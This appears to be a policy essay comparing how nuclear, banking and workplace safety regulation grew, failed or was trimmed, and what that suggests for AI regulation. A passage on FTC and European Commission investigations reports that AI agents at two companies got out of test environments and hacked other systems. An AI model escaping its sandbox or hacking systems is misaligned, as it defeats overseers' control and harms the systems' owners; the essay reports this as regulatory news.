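The 30 percent figure covers only containment work, which made up 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, though people sometimes quote it as the share of all nuclear costs that comes from safety rules. Even for the containment building, the figure may be too low, because the largest design change was made partly for safety. That change was a switch to a cooling system that works without operators or pumps in an emergency, and it required a steel shell five times as thick. How the costs are divided among causes also depends on the researchers' judgment about what motivated each change.

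The evidence suggests that safety rules contributed a good deal to the rise in costs, as did poor management and new designs. The rules probably raised costs more by changing during construction than by being numerous. This evidence doesn't measure safety, but making a reactor too expensive to build can harm people indirectly if a coal plant runs in its place.

### What happened to safety

American plants became much more reliable after 1979. In 1980 the average reactor produced less than 60 percent of the electricity it could have produced running at full power all year. By the early 2000s the figure was around 90 percent. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and no American commercial reactor has had another meltdown. All this happened while the rulebook was growing, which counts against the view that the NRC had already passed the point where more rules reduce safety.

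This doesn't prove the new rules helped, because other things changed too. In December 1979, following the Kemeny Commission's advice, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO shares the grades with the utility's chief executive but not with the public. A bad grade embarrasses the chief executive in front of peers and can raise the plant's insurance premiums.

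Peer reviewers can notice a sloppy control room even when it breaks no rule. An accident at the company they review could also ruin their own, since another Three Mile Island might have closed every plant in the country. But INPO couldn't close plants, and it spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then criticized the company's management to its board, and top executives lost their jobs. Both bodies seem to have been necessary, which fits Landau's argument for overlapping checks that work in different ways.

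Every American plant came under INPO and the new NRC rules at about the same time, so researchers can't compare plants with and without either. AI companies would find it hard to share their mistakes as utilities did through INPO, because most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies and could do so without helping a competitor.

Around 2000, many US states let electricity prices follow the market, and utilities sold about half of US reactors to independent companies. Some people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse and may have improved. The sold plants had fewer unplanned shutdowns and other power disruptions, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among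 workers, even though they produced more electricity.

Hausman's explanation is that a plant selling at market prices loses a lot of money whenever it stops, so its owner has reason to prevent the incidents that stop it. She warns that the result relies on the NRC's power to close unsafe plants and might not hold if safety rules became weaker. She also notes that her estimates are noisy because these events are rare, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

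Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reran the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safer reading is that profit-seeking owners did no visible harm under strong oversight. Ownership also can't explain most of the improvement since 1979, because half of the sales came in 2001 or later, when reliability was already high.

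### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the stuck valve in 1977, came close to a much worse accident in 2002. That March, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which wasn't designed to withstand the pressure, was holding back the water around the core.

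The people in charge already knew most of this. The NRC had told plants in 1988 to have programs against boric acid corrosion, and Davis-Besse had one on paper. NRC inspectors worked at the plant full time. Rust had been clogging filters in the containment building for years, and photographs from 2000 showed rust-colored deposits on the lid. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer.

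The NRC nearly caught the problem in the fall of 2001. After cracks appeared at another plant, it asked operators of the riskiest reactors to inspect the same part of the lid by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refueling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the expense had strongly influenced the decision.

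Davis-Besse supports part of Kemeny's argument, because people took the existence of a required program as a sign that somebody was controlling the corrosion. A person with a flashlight and enough time to clean the lid could have found the hole, while another written program would have done nothing. However, the NRC delayed because it backed down from the right concern when acting on it would have been expensive for the company, not because it had too many rules. Regulators who treat every new demand as suspect overhead may back down more often.

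### Two brakes on new rules

The NRC's *backfit rule*, which took roughly its present form in the 1980s, limits when the NRC can add requirements for existing plants. It usually can't impose a new requirement unless the change would substantially increase safety and the improvement justifies the expense. This test doesn't apply if the plant is breaking an existing requirement, or if the NRC decides the change is necessary to protect the public adequately.

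Suppose a severe accident at a reactor has a chance of one in 100,000 each year and would expose the public to 10 million person-rem, a measure that adds up the radiation doses of everyone affected. A new filter would halve the dose. On average it would avoid

1/100,000 × 5 million = 50 person-rem a year

The NRC values a person-rem at a little over $5,000. At $5,000, the filter is worth $250,000 a year, or $5 million over 20 years if future benefits count as much as present ones. A filter that cost $15 million would therefore fail a cost-benefit test. It would break even if an accident were three times as likely as estimated, and nobody can estimate such small chances to within a factor of three.

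The NRC had a similar dispute after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Its staff wanted filters on the emergency vents of about 30 American reactors. The measurable benefits were smaller than the cost, so the staff argued that filters would also protect people against accidents that its calculations had missed. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015. Whether that was a good decision depends on how much one trusts the staff's calculations.

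The backfit rule requires officials to explain what a requirement would achieve, which most AI rules have not had to do. But officials apply it to one proposal at a time, so twenty requirements could each pass and still compete for the same engineers. It also applies only to new requirements, so an old rule can stay in force without ever passing the test. Ruhl and Salzman's criticism of reforms that judge each rule separately applies here. They would also object to simply cutting the number of rules, because if every rule in a system is good, it is unclear which one a reformer should remove.

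The NRC tried to address the combined burden with a program on the *cumulative effects of regulation*, which it expanded after 2011. Staff now ask companies what other deadlines they face, publish draft guidance alongside a proposed rule, and hold a public meeting about the timetable before the rule is final. This helps a plant avoid doing three large projects in the same year, but it removes almost none of the work.

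### The rewriting of the rules, 2024 to 2026

Even attempts to simplify nuclear licensing have added to the rules. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules suited to new kinds of reactors. The draft that staff sent to the commissioners in 2023 was more than a thousand pages long and added a third licensing route without replacing either of the existing two.

The bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, mostly changed how the NRC works. It lowered the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews, required the agency to include efficiency in its mission, and set a 25-month limit for deciding on some new reactors at existing sites. Faster reviews seem possible without weaker standards. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's proposed Wyoming reactor. The evaluation took about 18 months instead of the planned 27,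 under rules that predate the current rewrite.

President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to decide on any new reactor application within 18 months and to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 23, 2026. The NRC was also to reconsider its assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation carries some risk, an assumption that underlies many of its requirements to reduce exposure further. A separate order from April 2025 called for expiry dates on energy rules.

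Parts of the order fit the evidence well. It called for strict limits on when the NRC can demand design changes after construction has begun, and changing designs were one of the causes of the cost increase in the 1970s and 1980s. Revising all the rules together also gives officials a chance to find conflicts between them, which the backfit rule doesn't do. But 18 months is very little time for that, given that California couldn't settle its canning rules in three years. As of early December, a rule completed on schedule would be less than two weeks old, so nobody can know yet how the rewriting has affected safety.

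Critics worry most about the NRC's independence. The president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and the administration has given the White House a larger role in reviewing the agency's rules. Another order let the Energy Department approve some test reactors without an NRC license. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety and security orders for those reactors without public notice and cut hundreds of pages. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, argues that the system under attack has prevented another Three Mile Island.

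Lyman can't prove that, for the same reason nobody can prove INPO did it. But the Kemeny report, which supporters of deregulation like to quote, gives the critics some support. It criticized the NRC for being so absorbed in licensing plants that safety came second. An agency with 18 months to approve or reject every new reactor could easily become absorbed in licensing again.

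## Banking: complex rules, overlapping regulators and overloaded supervisors

More than 400 American banks failed in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, enough for economists to test whether complicated rules identify weak banks better than simple ones. Reactor accidents are too rare for a similar test of long and short rulebooks. Banks also have several regulators at once, as AI companies soon will.

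### A simple ratio and a complicated one

A bank's capital is roughly what would remain for its owners if it sold all its assets and paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses when loans go bad, so regulators require a minimum. The *leverage ratio* divides capital by the bank's total assets. The *risk-weighted ratio* does the same but counts safer assets for less.

Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital, $50 billion of government bonds and $50 billion of business loans. Its leverage ratio is 4/100, or 4 percent. If the bonds have a risk weight of zero and the loans have a risk weight of 100 percent, its risk-weighted ratio is 4/50, or 8 percent. If the bank then adopts a model that cuts the loans' weight to 50 percent, the risk-weighted ratio doubles to 16 percent, although the bank is no safer.

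The Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, began in 1988 with five risk weights and 30 pages. Later versions let banks use their own models. By 2010 the rules ran to 616 pages, and a large bank might need several million calculations to apply them. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, tested whether the added detail helped.

In a sample of about 100 banks that each had over $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 later failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of these 37 banks were not reliably different from those of the survivors. Their leverage ratios were lower by 1.2 percentage points on average, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

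The result reversed for about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. In that group, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not reliably. One possible reason is that American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, and some may have met it and then bought riskier assets, a change the leverage ratio doesn't measure. Detailed risk weights may also work better for small banks with ordinary loans.

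Haldane and Madouros then tried to predict the American failures from small samples. They fitted a formula with five measures of a bank's health to 100 randomly chosen banks, used it to predict failures among the others, and repeated this 10,000 times. The formula did worse than any one of its measures alone, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. When fitted to 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and government debt a bank held. A complicated formula fitted to few cases tends to reflect chance patterns that don't hold in other cases.

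Later work mostly agrees. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* analyzed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) also favors simple measures for large banks, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks because two of its authors did the research behind the original speech.

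A simple leverage ratio still has weaknesses. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, found that a leverage requirement leads banks to take slightly more risk, though the extra capital more than offsets it. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) defend having several requirements, each aimed at a different weakness. They found that two capital ratios and a measure of stable funding, used together, raised fewer false alarms about large banks than any one of them alone. This result supports combining a few different requirements, but it doesn't justify 616 pages of rules.

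AI regulators have even less data than bank regulators. Nobody has a sample of AI catastrophes, so a detailed formula for scoring a model's risk would rest largely on guesses. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations is closer to a leverage ratio. It is crude and misses the smaller models that worried Newsom, but a company can't easily argue with it. A developer's judgment that its own model is below a danger threshold is more like a bank's internal model, because the company picks the method that determines how much it must spend on safeguards.

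### Two examiners for the same bank

Many American banks have both a state and a federal regulator. To reduce the work for banks, a 1994 law led the two regulators to take turns examining most of the smaller ones, instead of both examining a bank in the same year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the regulators. Because the schedule determined which regulator examined a bank, the tougher one did not systematically get the weaker banks.

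Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners undid some of this by raising ratings more often. Under federal examiners, the same banks reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios.

States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and a bank whose state and federal examiners differed more was more likely to fail later. States differ in other ways too, so leniency may not account for all of this pattern. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high and where their agencies lacked money and trained staff. They found no sign that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks.

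Having the regulators take turns also made supervision more lenient than having both examine the banks at once. Ending the duplicate examinations reduced overhead, but it also removed the stricter examiner half the time. A rating is an examiner's judgment, though, and a strict judgment can be wrong. The banks in the study were also mostly small and in good condition, because only banks rated 1 or 2 qualified for the rotation.

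Overlapping regulators can also delay action at a large bank. Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in 2008, the biggest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators blamed much of the failure on delays caused by inconsistent oversight from the bank's two federal regulators.

For the overhead of overlap, the best evidence comes from companies in general. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, used software to sort the US government's daily publication of rules and notices into 100 topics, and measured how widely each topic was spread across agencies. If agency i has a share sᵢ of the activity on a topic, a simple index of this kind is

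1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …)

It is 0 when one agency covers a topic alone and 0.75 when four share it equally. They then weighted each topic by its share of each company's annual report.

The final data covered 60,573 company-years. Companies with more fragmented oversight had higher administrative costs and lower productivity, profits and growth, and small companies were more likely to leave the industry. The effects were weaker when agencies wrote documents together, which suggests that inconsistent demands do more harm than repeated ones. Companies with more fragmented oversight also spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they had no single agency to win over.

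None of this measures safety, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues themselves caution against reading the results as conclusive evidence on whether federal rules work.

For AI companies, this suggests that complying with near-identical duties in three states should cost less than complying with Europe's different definitions and deadlines. It doesn't show which regulator to keep if governments decide to remove one. That choice mattered a good deal in banking, and nobody yet knows which AI regulator will be the strict one.

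### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held the deposits of technology companies, mostly in accounts too large for government insurance to cover in full. It invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Its customers were withdrawing cash at the same time. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

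The Federal Reserve, the bank's federal supervisor, published a review of its own work that April. Examiners had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, not counting four on consumer protection. According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), that was triple the average for similar banks. The table groups the findings by subject.

| Subject | Open findings | Oldest |
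|---|---|---|
| Technology, data security and suppliers | 15 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity, the ability to pay out cash on demand | 6 | November 2021 |
| Lending and loan losses | 3 | August 2021 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | May 2022 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | June 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | November 2022 |
| Interest rates | 1 | November 2022 |

Examiners could have acted on interest rates much earlier. The bank broke its own limits on long-term interest rate risk most of the time from September 2020, and the breaches were visible in the examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes a single examiner who covered interest rates and investments, and sometimes two more subjects, in two to three weeks. Supervisors discussed a full examination of interest rate risk for 2022 but postponed it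 so that they could examine governance and liquidity first. They rescheduled it for the third quarter of 2023, and the bank failed before it could take place.

Examiners postponed one important subject to make time for two others, liquidity and governance, which were both real causes of the failure. They were short of time even for the essentials, so the postponement doesn't quite support concluding from the table that computer passwords crowded out the danger that mattered.

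The bank responded to several warnings by changing its models. In August 2022, its stress test showed that it could run about $18 billion short of cash within 30 days. In October, managers changed assumptions in the test and cut the projected need by roughly $13 billion. They had already made the interest rate risk look smaller by changing an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits. Neither change gave the bank more cash. The reviewers thought that management was answering the examiners' findings more than it was managing the risks, which is a clear case of box-ticking.

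The simple leverage ratio wouldn't have revealed this either. SVB's ratio was about 8 percent at the end of 2022, well above the 3 percent Basel minimum, because the ratio doesn't measure how much a bond's value will fall when interest rates rise.

Supervisors were slow to escalate. In the fall of 2021 a new team of examiners considered lowering the bank's rating for governance, but decided to gather more evidence first because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory in May. The lower rating came out in August 2022. It should normally have led to an agreement committing the bank to specific repairs, but the agreement needed input from the San Francisco Fed, two divisions in Washington and the California regulator. They were still working on a draft when the bank failed seven months later.

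### Too much process or looser rules

One reading of this history is that supervision had become mere procedure. Examiners produced findings and drafts, but nobody made the bank reduce its risk. A competing reading is that Congress and the Fed had loosened the rules. A 2018 law and the Fed's follow-up raised the asset threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years.

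The Fed's 2023 review contains strong evidence for the second reading. Hours spent supervising SVB fell from 2017 to 2019 while the bank grew quickly. Across the Fed, the number of supervisors fell by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while banks' assets grew by 37 percent. The reviewers estimated that SVB would also have fallen about 9 percent short of the old liquidity requirement in December 2022, but they did not claim that tougher rules would have saved the bank.

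But loosening supervision also created some of the excess process. Staff told the reviewers that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to have stronger evidence before criticizing one. They responded by spending more time collecting evidence, and sometimes by not acting at all.

bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, argues that not everything traces back to 2018, and a newer review agrees. Michelle Bowman, who now runs supervision at the Fed, commissioned it from a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, its first findings in September 2026 blamed a culture of risk aversion and scattered decision-making, not deregulation. That installment mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews. CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026) reports that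 the second installment, from November 30, drew on interviews with current and former officials. It found that supervisors knew of major weaknesses months before the failure, and that the Fed's operating problems kept recurring under different officials and policies.

Both reviews have a credibility problem. In the 2023 review, the Fed assessed its own conduct, and the official in charge had replaced the one who oversaw the loosening. Senators pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Bowman voted for that loosening. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* adds that Randal Quarles, the Fed's head of supervision during the loosening, has done work for the consulting firm. The two accounts disagree much more about blame than about the facts, and both describe people who saw a danger and took too long to act on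 it.

### What the Fed changed in 2025 and 2026

The Fed began to reorganize supervision before the new review had reported. In the fall of 2025 it told examiners to concentrate on risks of material financial harm and spend less effort on procedures and documentation. Bowman planned to cut the supervision staff in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Two other bank regulators proposed similar limits on formal findings. In testimony on November 30, Bowman cited the new review to support her overhaul, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

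The narrower focus fits part of the evidence, since an examiner who ranked SVB's problems by the money at stake would have put interest rates near the top. The staff cuts fit the evidence poorly. Haldane and Madouros also wanted fewer supervisors, but they wanted much more experienced ones, and cutting jobs doesn't give the remaining staff more experience.

The Fed also relaxed its ratings in November 2025, so a large bank can now count as "well managed" with one deficient rating out of three. SVB had one deficient rating in August 2022, so under the new system it would have stayed "well managed" until it failed. Examiners first noticed its weak governance, and they might now hesitate to pursue such a problem at a bank whose financial results still look good.

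### Agencies that have to neglect something

The political scientists Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach and colleagues study what happens to agencies as laws accumulate. An agency with more duties than its staff can handle does some of them properly and delays, skimps on or drops others, which they call *policy triage*. Adding rules then weakens even good ones, because the same people have to enforce all of them.

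In a 2024 article, Knill, Steinebach and two coauthors compared environmental and social policy in 21 wealthy countries over more than 40 years. Governments generally adopted policies faster than they expanded the capacity to carry them out. The gap was smaller where policymakers also had to deal with the consequences of their policies, or where enforcement agencies could easily make their problems heard. In related work, the group found that some European agencies avoid serious triage because they win more money or because committed staff find ways to compensate.

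This research mostly measures workloads and neglected tasks rather than deaths or pollution, and it covers agencies with far more laws to enforce than any AI regulator has. It still explains why enforcement of existing duties can fall when a legislature adds an AI safety duty.

### How many people watch AI companies

Before the current laws, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues concluded in their essay *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that no US agency was well placed or resourced to audit AI. Several agencies now have that job. California and Illinois gave it to emergency management agencies, which usually deal with fires, floods and storms, but New York chose its bank and insurance regulator, which has long experience of examining companies.

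In 2025, the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff. They also handle research funding, innovation policy and other parts of the AI Act, so only some of them monitor the most capable models. At the end of 2022, the Fed had 15 of a planned 20 full-time people on SVB alone, and they still couldn't examine everything that mattered that year. An AI company may need less attention than a bank with $200 billion in assets, but its risks are newer and harder to measure.

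None of the three states has published the number of specialists who will read the companies' filings. Ziosi and colleagues say that California has to decide early how to triage information about incidents. Hiring could be hard because AI companies also recruit people with this expertise. One of the paper's contributors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI.

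An understaffed AI regulator would probably neglect work that outsiders can't see. Staff can chase a late report with an email, but an expert needs several days to read a quarterly summary closely enough to notice that a company has changed its method, and no one will complain if that reading isn't done. The same problem arose at SVB, where supervisors had plenty of documents on file and the bank had changed its assumptions. Requiring more filings would make the problem worse unless the legislature also funded staff to read them.

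### Two investigations of the same companies

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are looking into Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

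By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The investigations cover some of the same facts but apply different legal tests, so a company could fail either test and pass the other. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it examine whether the companies misled their customers, while the Commission can examine whether they met the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce risk.

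As with cyberattacks, the people who understand an incident will have to explain it more than once, though nobody has shown that this has delayed any safety work. The two regulators could reduce this overhead by accepting the same technical account of each incident. Similarly, the American agencies that wrote documents together seem to have imposed less of a burden.

The investigations, like fines for late reports, could discourage other developers from looking for incidents. Both regulators could counter this by being more lenient with developers that disclose incidents promptly.

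Still, a second investigator may be essential. The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the FTC might be the only one of the two that can get answers.

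## Sunset clauses, regulatory budgets and merged rulebooks: what they achieved

An agency with too few staff neglects some of its duties, and these may not be the least important. Governments have tried to choose more deliberately which rules to keep by setting expiry dates for rules, capping their total number or cost, or merging many rules into a few. Researchers know a fair amount about how these tools changed rulebooks and something about their effect on economic growth, but much less about their effect on safety.

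### Expiry dates

Under a sunset clause, a rule ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes this from a general sunset law, which makes a legislature review and reauthorize its agencies on a regular schedule. In Texas, an agency under review first evaluates itself. Staff of the state's Sunset Advisory Commission then assess its performance, its costs and whether Texas still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. The legislature then votes on a bill to continue the agency, often with changes, and the agency closes if no bill passes.

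Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982, according to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002). Common Cause, which had campaigned for the laws, reported in *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) that they had made legislatures more interested in overseeing agencies and better at it. Enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s, and the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* notes that several states repealed or replaced theirs. The usual complaints were that reviews took a lot of staff time and attracted lobbyists, and that legislatures renewed nearly everything they examined.

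Texas kept its sunset law and is usually cited as the success story. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programs and closed another 54 but moved or merged their work, so about five in six reviews led to neither outcome. The commission estimates a return of $17 for every dollar of its funding since 1985. Its older calculation, for 1982 to 2013, found $945.6 million in gains from $37.2 million in spending, or about $25 per dollar. Both figures are the commission's own estimates, and neither measures whether Texans became safer.

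The threat of closure makes legislators pay attention. But a bill to continue an important agency has to pass, so interest groups try to add their own measures to it. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that these groups have used the process to make government bigger. In 2017 a fight over unrelated bills stopped the legislature from renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to keep it open.

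Australia puts expiry dates on regulations rather than on agencies. Most federal regulations lapse after ten years, a period the government chose partly to give officials enough time to review them. If an agency still needs a regulation, it has to make and register a replacement before then or ask for a deferral. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) warns that missing the date can have significant legal consequences.

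A government with 200 regulations and a ten-year limit has to review 20 a year. If a careful review takes one official six months, that is full-time work for ten people. A five-year limit would require twenty people. If the government has only four, they can spend about ten weeks on each regulation, so they will probably renew most of them after a quick look.

Australian procedure gives officials who are short of time an incentive to decide that a regulation works well. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, an agency must complete a full impact analysis before it remakes a regulation that it hasn't assessed as effective and efficient. If the agency decides that the regulation meets that standard, a self-assessment is generally enough.

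*Australian Parliament Cleans Up Stock* (2012) describes a 2012 act that eased the workload by removing about 12,000 regulations at once, staggering the expiry dates of others and making it easier to review all the regulations for one industry together. The removals achieved less than their number suggests, because those regulations had already served their purpose and few people can have been spending time on them.

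Britain attempted a much faster version. After leaving the European Union, it kept thousands of EU-derived laws on food, chemicals, working hours and other subjects. A bill from September 2022 would have ended most of them on December 31, 2023, unless ministers acted to save them. Officials didn't have a complete list. They had found about 2,400 of these laws by the summer of 2022 and about 4,800 by the following spring, so a useful protection could have lapsed because nobody knew it was there. In May 2023 the government dropped the automatic expiry and instead listed nearly 600 laws to revoke, many of them obsolete. The minister in charge, Kemi Badenoch, said the deadline had led officials to concentrate on which laws to preserve instead of on meaningful reform.

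The US executive order of April 2025 on energy rules has had similar problems. It required ten agencies to set expiry dates but exempted permitting systems, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Sunsets 53 Regulations in Response to April Executive Order* (2025). An agency can extend a date after inviting public comment on the rule's costs and benefits. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) picked 53 regulations that it called "outdated and unnecessary". They were due to lapse in December 2026 unless FERC extended them. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Streamlines Rules with Sunset Provisions* (2025) told companies that "not much" would change for two common kinds of filing.

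The Energy Department's plan covered 21 parts of its rulebook. Some were clearly out of date, such as guidelines for the abandoned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, but another was the program that protects contractors' employees who report dangers or wrongdoing. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports an objection that the rules would expire even if the department never held the comment periods it had promised. The department withdrew the plan in July, but an identical proposal is still pending. The nuclear regulator also had to withdraw part of its own version.

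### Budgets for rules

A regulatory budget limits the total number or cost of rules. An agency that wants a new rule has to remove old ones first, which gives it a reason to look for unnecessary rules it would otherwise leave in place.

| Government | Exchange | What officials counted |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, from 2001 | At least two out for one in at first | Individual requirements |
| Canada, from 2012, in law since 2015 | One for one | Regulations, and the cost of their paperwork |
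| Britain, from 2011 | One out for one in; two from 2013; three from 2016 | Net cost to business |
| United States, 2017–2021 | Two for one, with a cap on total cost | Rules and their estimated cost |
| United States, from 2025 | Ten for one, with a cap on total cost | Rules and their estimated cost |

British Columbia has the best record. In 2001 its new government promised to cut the regulatory burden by a third within three years. *Cutting Red Tape in Canada*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes a policy only seven pages long, with a checklist and an exemption form. Ministers had to confirm that each new rule was necessary, cost-effective and based on evidence, so the policy tested the quality of new rules as well as limiting their number. Mercatus reports that the province had 48 percent fewer requirements by 2017.

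*Regulation and Economic Growth* (Coffey and McLaughlin, 2022) estimated that British Columbia's regulatory budget raised the province's growth rate by about 25 percent, which would take an economy from 2 percent growth a year to 2.5 percent. It compared the change in British Columbia's growth after 2001 with the change in other provinces over the same years. This method assumes that nothing else affected growth in British Columbia alone, but the same government also cut income taxes sharply in 2001. The budget may still have helped, though probably by less than 25 percent.

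They also used a database that measures regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must". A requirement that roofers wear harnesses counts the same as a requirement that applicants use blue ink. This method is quick and hard to manipulate, but it can't distinguish safeguards from unnecessary rules.

The evidence on safety in British Columbia is thinner. In *Testimony on the Benefits of a Deregulatory Agenda*, Jones (2018) told Congress that the province had shown that large cuts need not harm health, safety or the environment. But Jones worked for Canada's small-business lobby, which had pressed for such policies. Nobody seems to have compared injuries across provinces as carefully as Coffey and McLaughlin compared growth.

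Canada's federal one-for-one rule, which Broughel (2022) lists among many countries' experiments with regulatory budgets, is narrower. It requires agencies to offset the cost of paperwork but not of protective equipment or safer machinery. Under the 2015 law, the rule must also not compromise public health or safety. An agency can therefore require a new safety device without dropping an old requirement, as long as the new one adds no paperwork. The R Street Institute (2018), another free-market group, found the early federal evidence encouraging, but it was mainly interested in investment and growth.

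Under the 2017 US executive order, agencies estimated the present value of each change's future costs and savings. For the first year, the White House announced 67 removals, 3 additions and $8.1 billion in savings. It counted only "significant" new rules but included smaller removals, so the 22-to-1 ratio of removals to additions exaggerated the change. President Biden revoked the order in 2021, and President Trump issued the ten-for-one version in 2025.

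A more basic weakness of a budget based on cost is that it doesn't count the deaths that rules prevent. Suppose an agency wants a rule that would cost companies $10 million a year and prevent five deaths. If it can remove a useless form that costs $10 million, everyone gains. Now suppose it has already removed the useless forms, and every $10 million of its remaining rules prevents two deaths. A one-for-one exchange still saves three lives on balance. But if the budget requires the agency to cut $3 of existing costs for every $1 it adds, it has to give up $30 million of rules that prevent six deaths in order to prevent five. It would do better to drop the new rule, which would leave those five deaths unprevented. Other laws may still require the agency to consider them.

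### Robens and the move to general duties

Britain's reform of workplace safety law in the 1970s went further than deleting rules one at a time. In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review the whole system. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) recounts that about 1,000 people a year were dying at work. The law consisted of nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations. In England alone, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared enforcement with local authorities. A new regulation took five years on average from first draft to law, and one took fifteen.

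The committee's 1972 report named "too much law" as the system's first defect. *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011) quotes a passage on some witnesses' view that the mass of law "may well have reached a point where it becomes counterproductive". The Kemeny Commission reached much the same view of nuclear rules in 1979. Robens thought that so many detailed rules encouraged apathy, because people came to see safety as the job of outside inspectors.

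Robens's best evidence was that only one in six accidents reported under the main factory law involved a breach of a specific regulation. He took this to mean that the rules missed the real causes, such as poor training and organization. But effective rules will also produce this pattern. If a regulation requires guards on saws and the guards prevent injuries, most of the remaining accidents will have other causes.

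Trade unions at first opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty, and wanted more inspectors and higher fines. The committee seems to have quickly dismissed the request for more resources. Robens was an awkward choice as chairman because he had been running the National Coal Board in 1966, when one of its waste tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. Still, the unions and employers eventually lobbied together for his proposals to become law.

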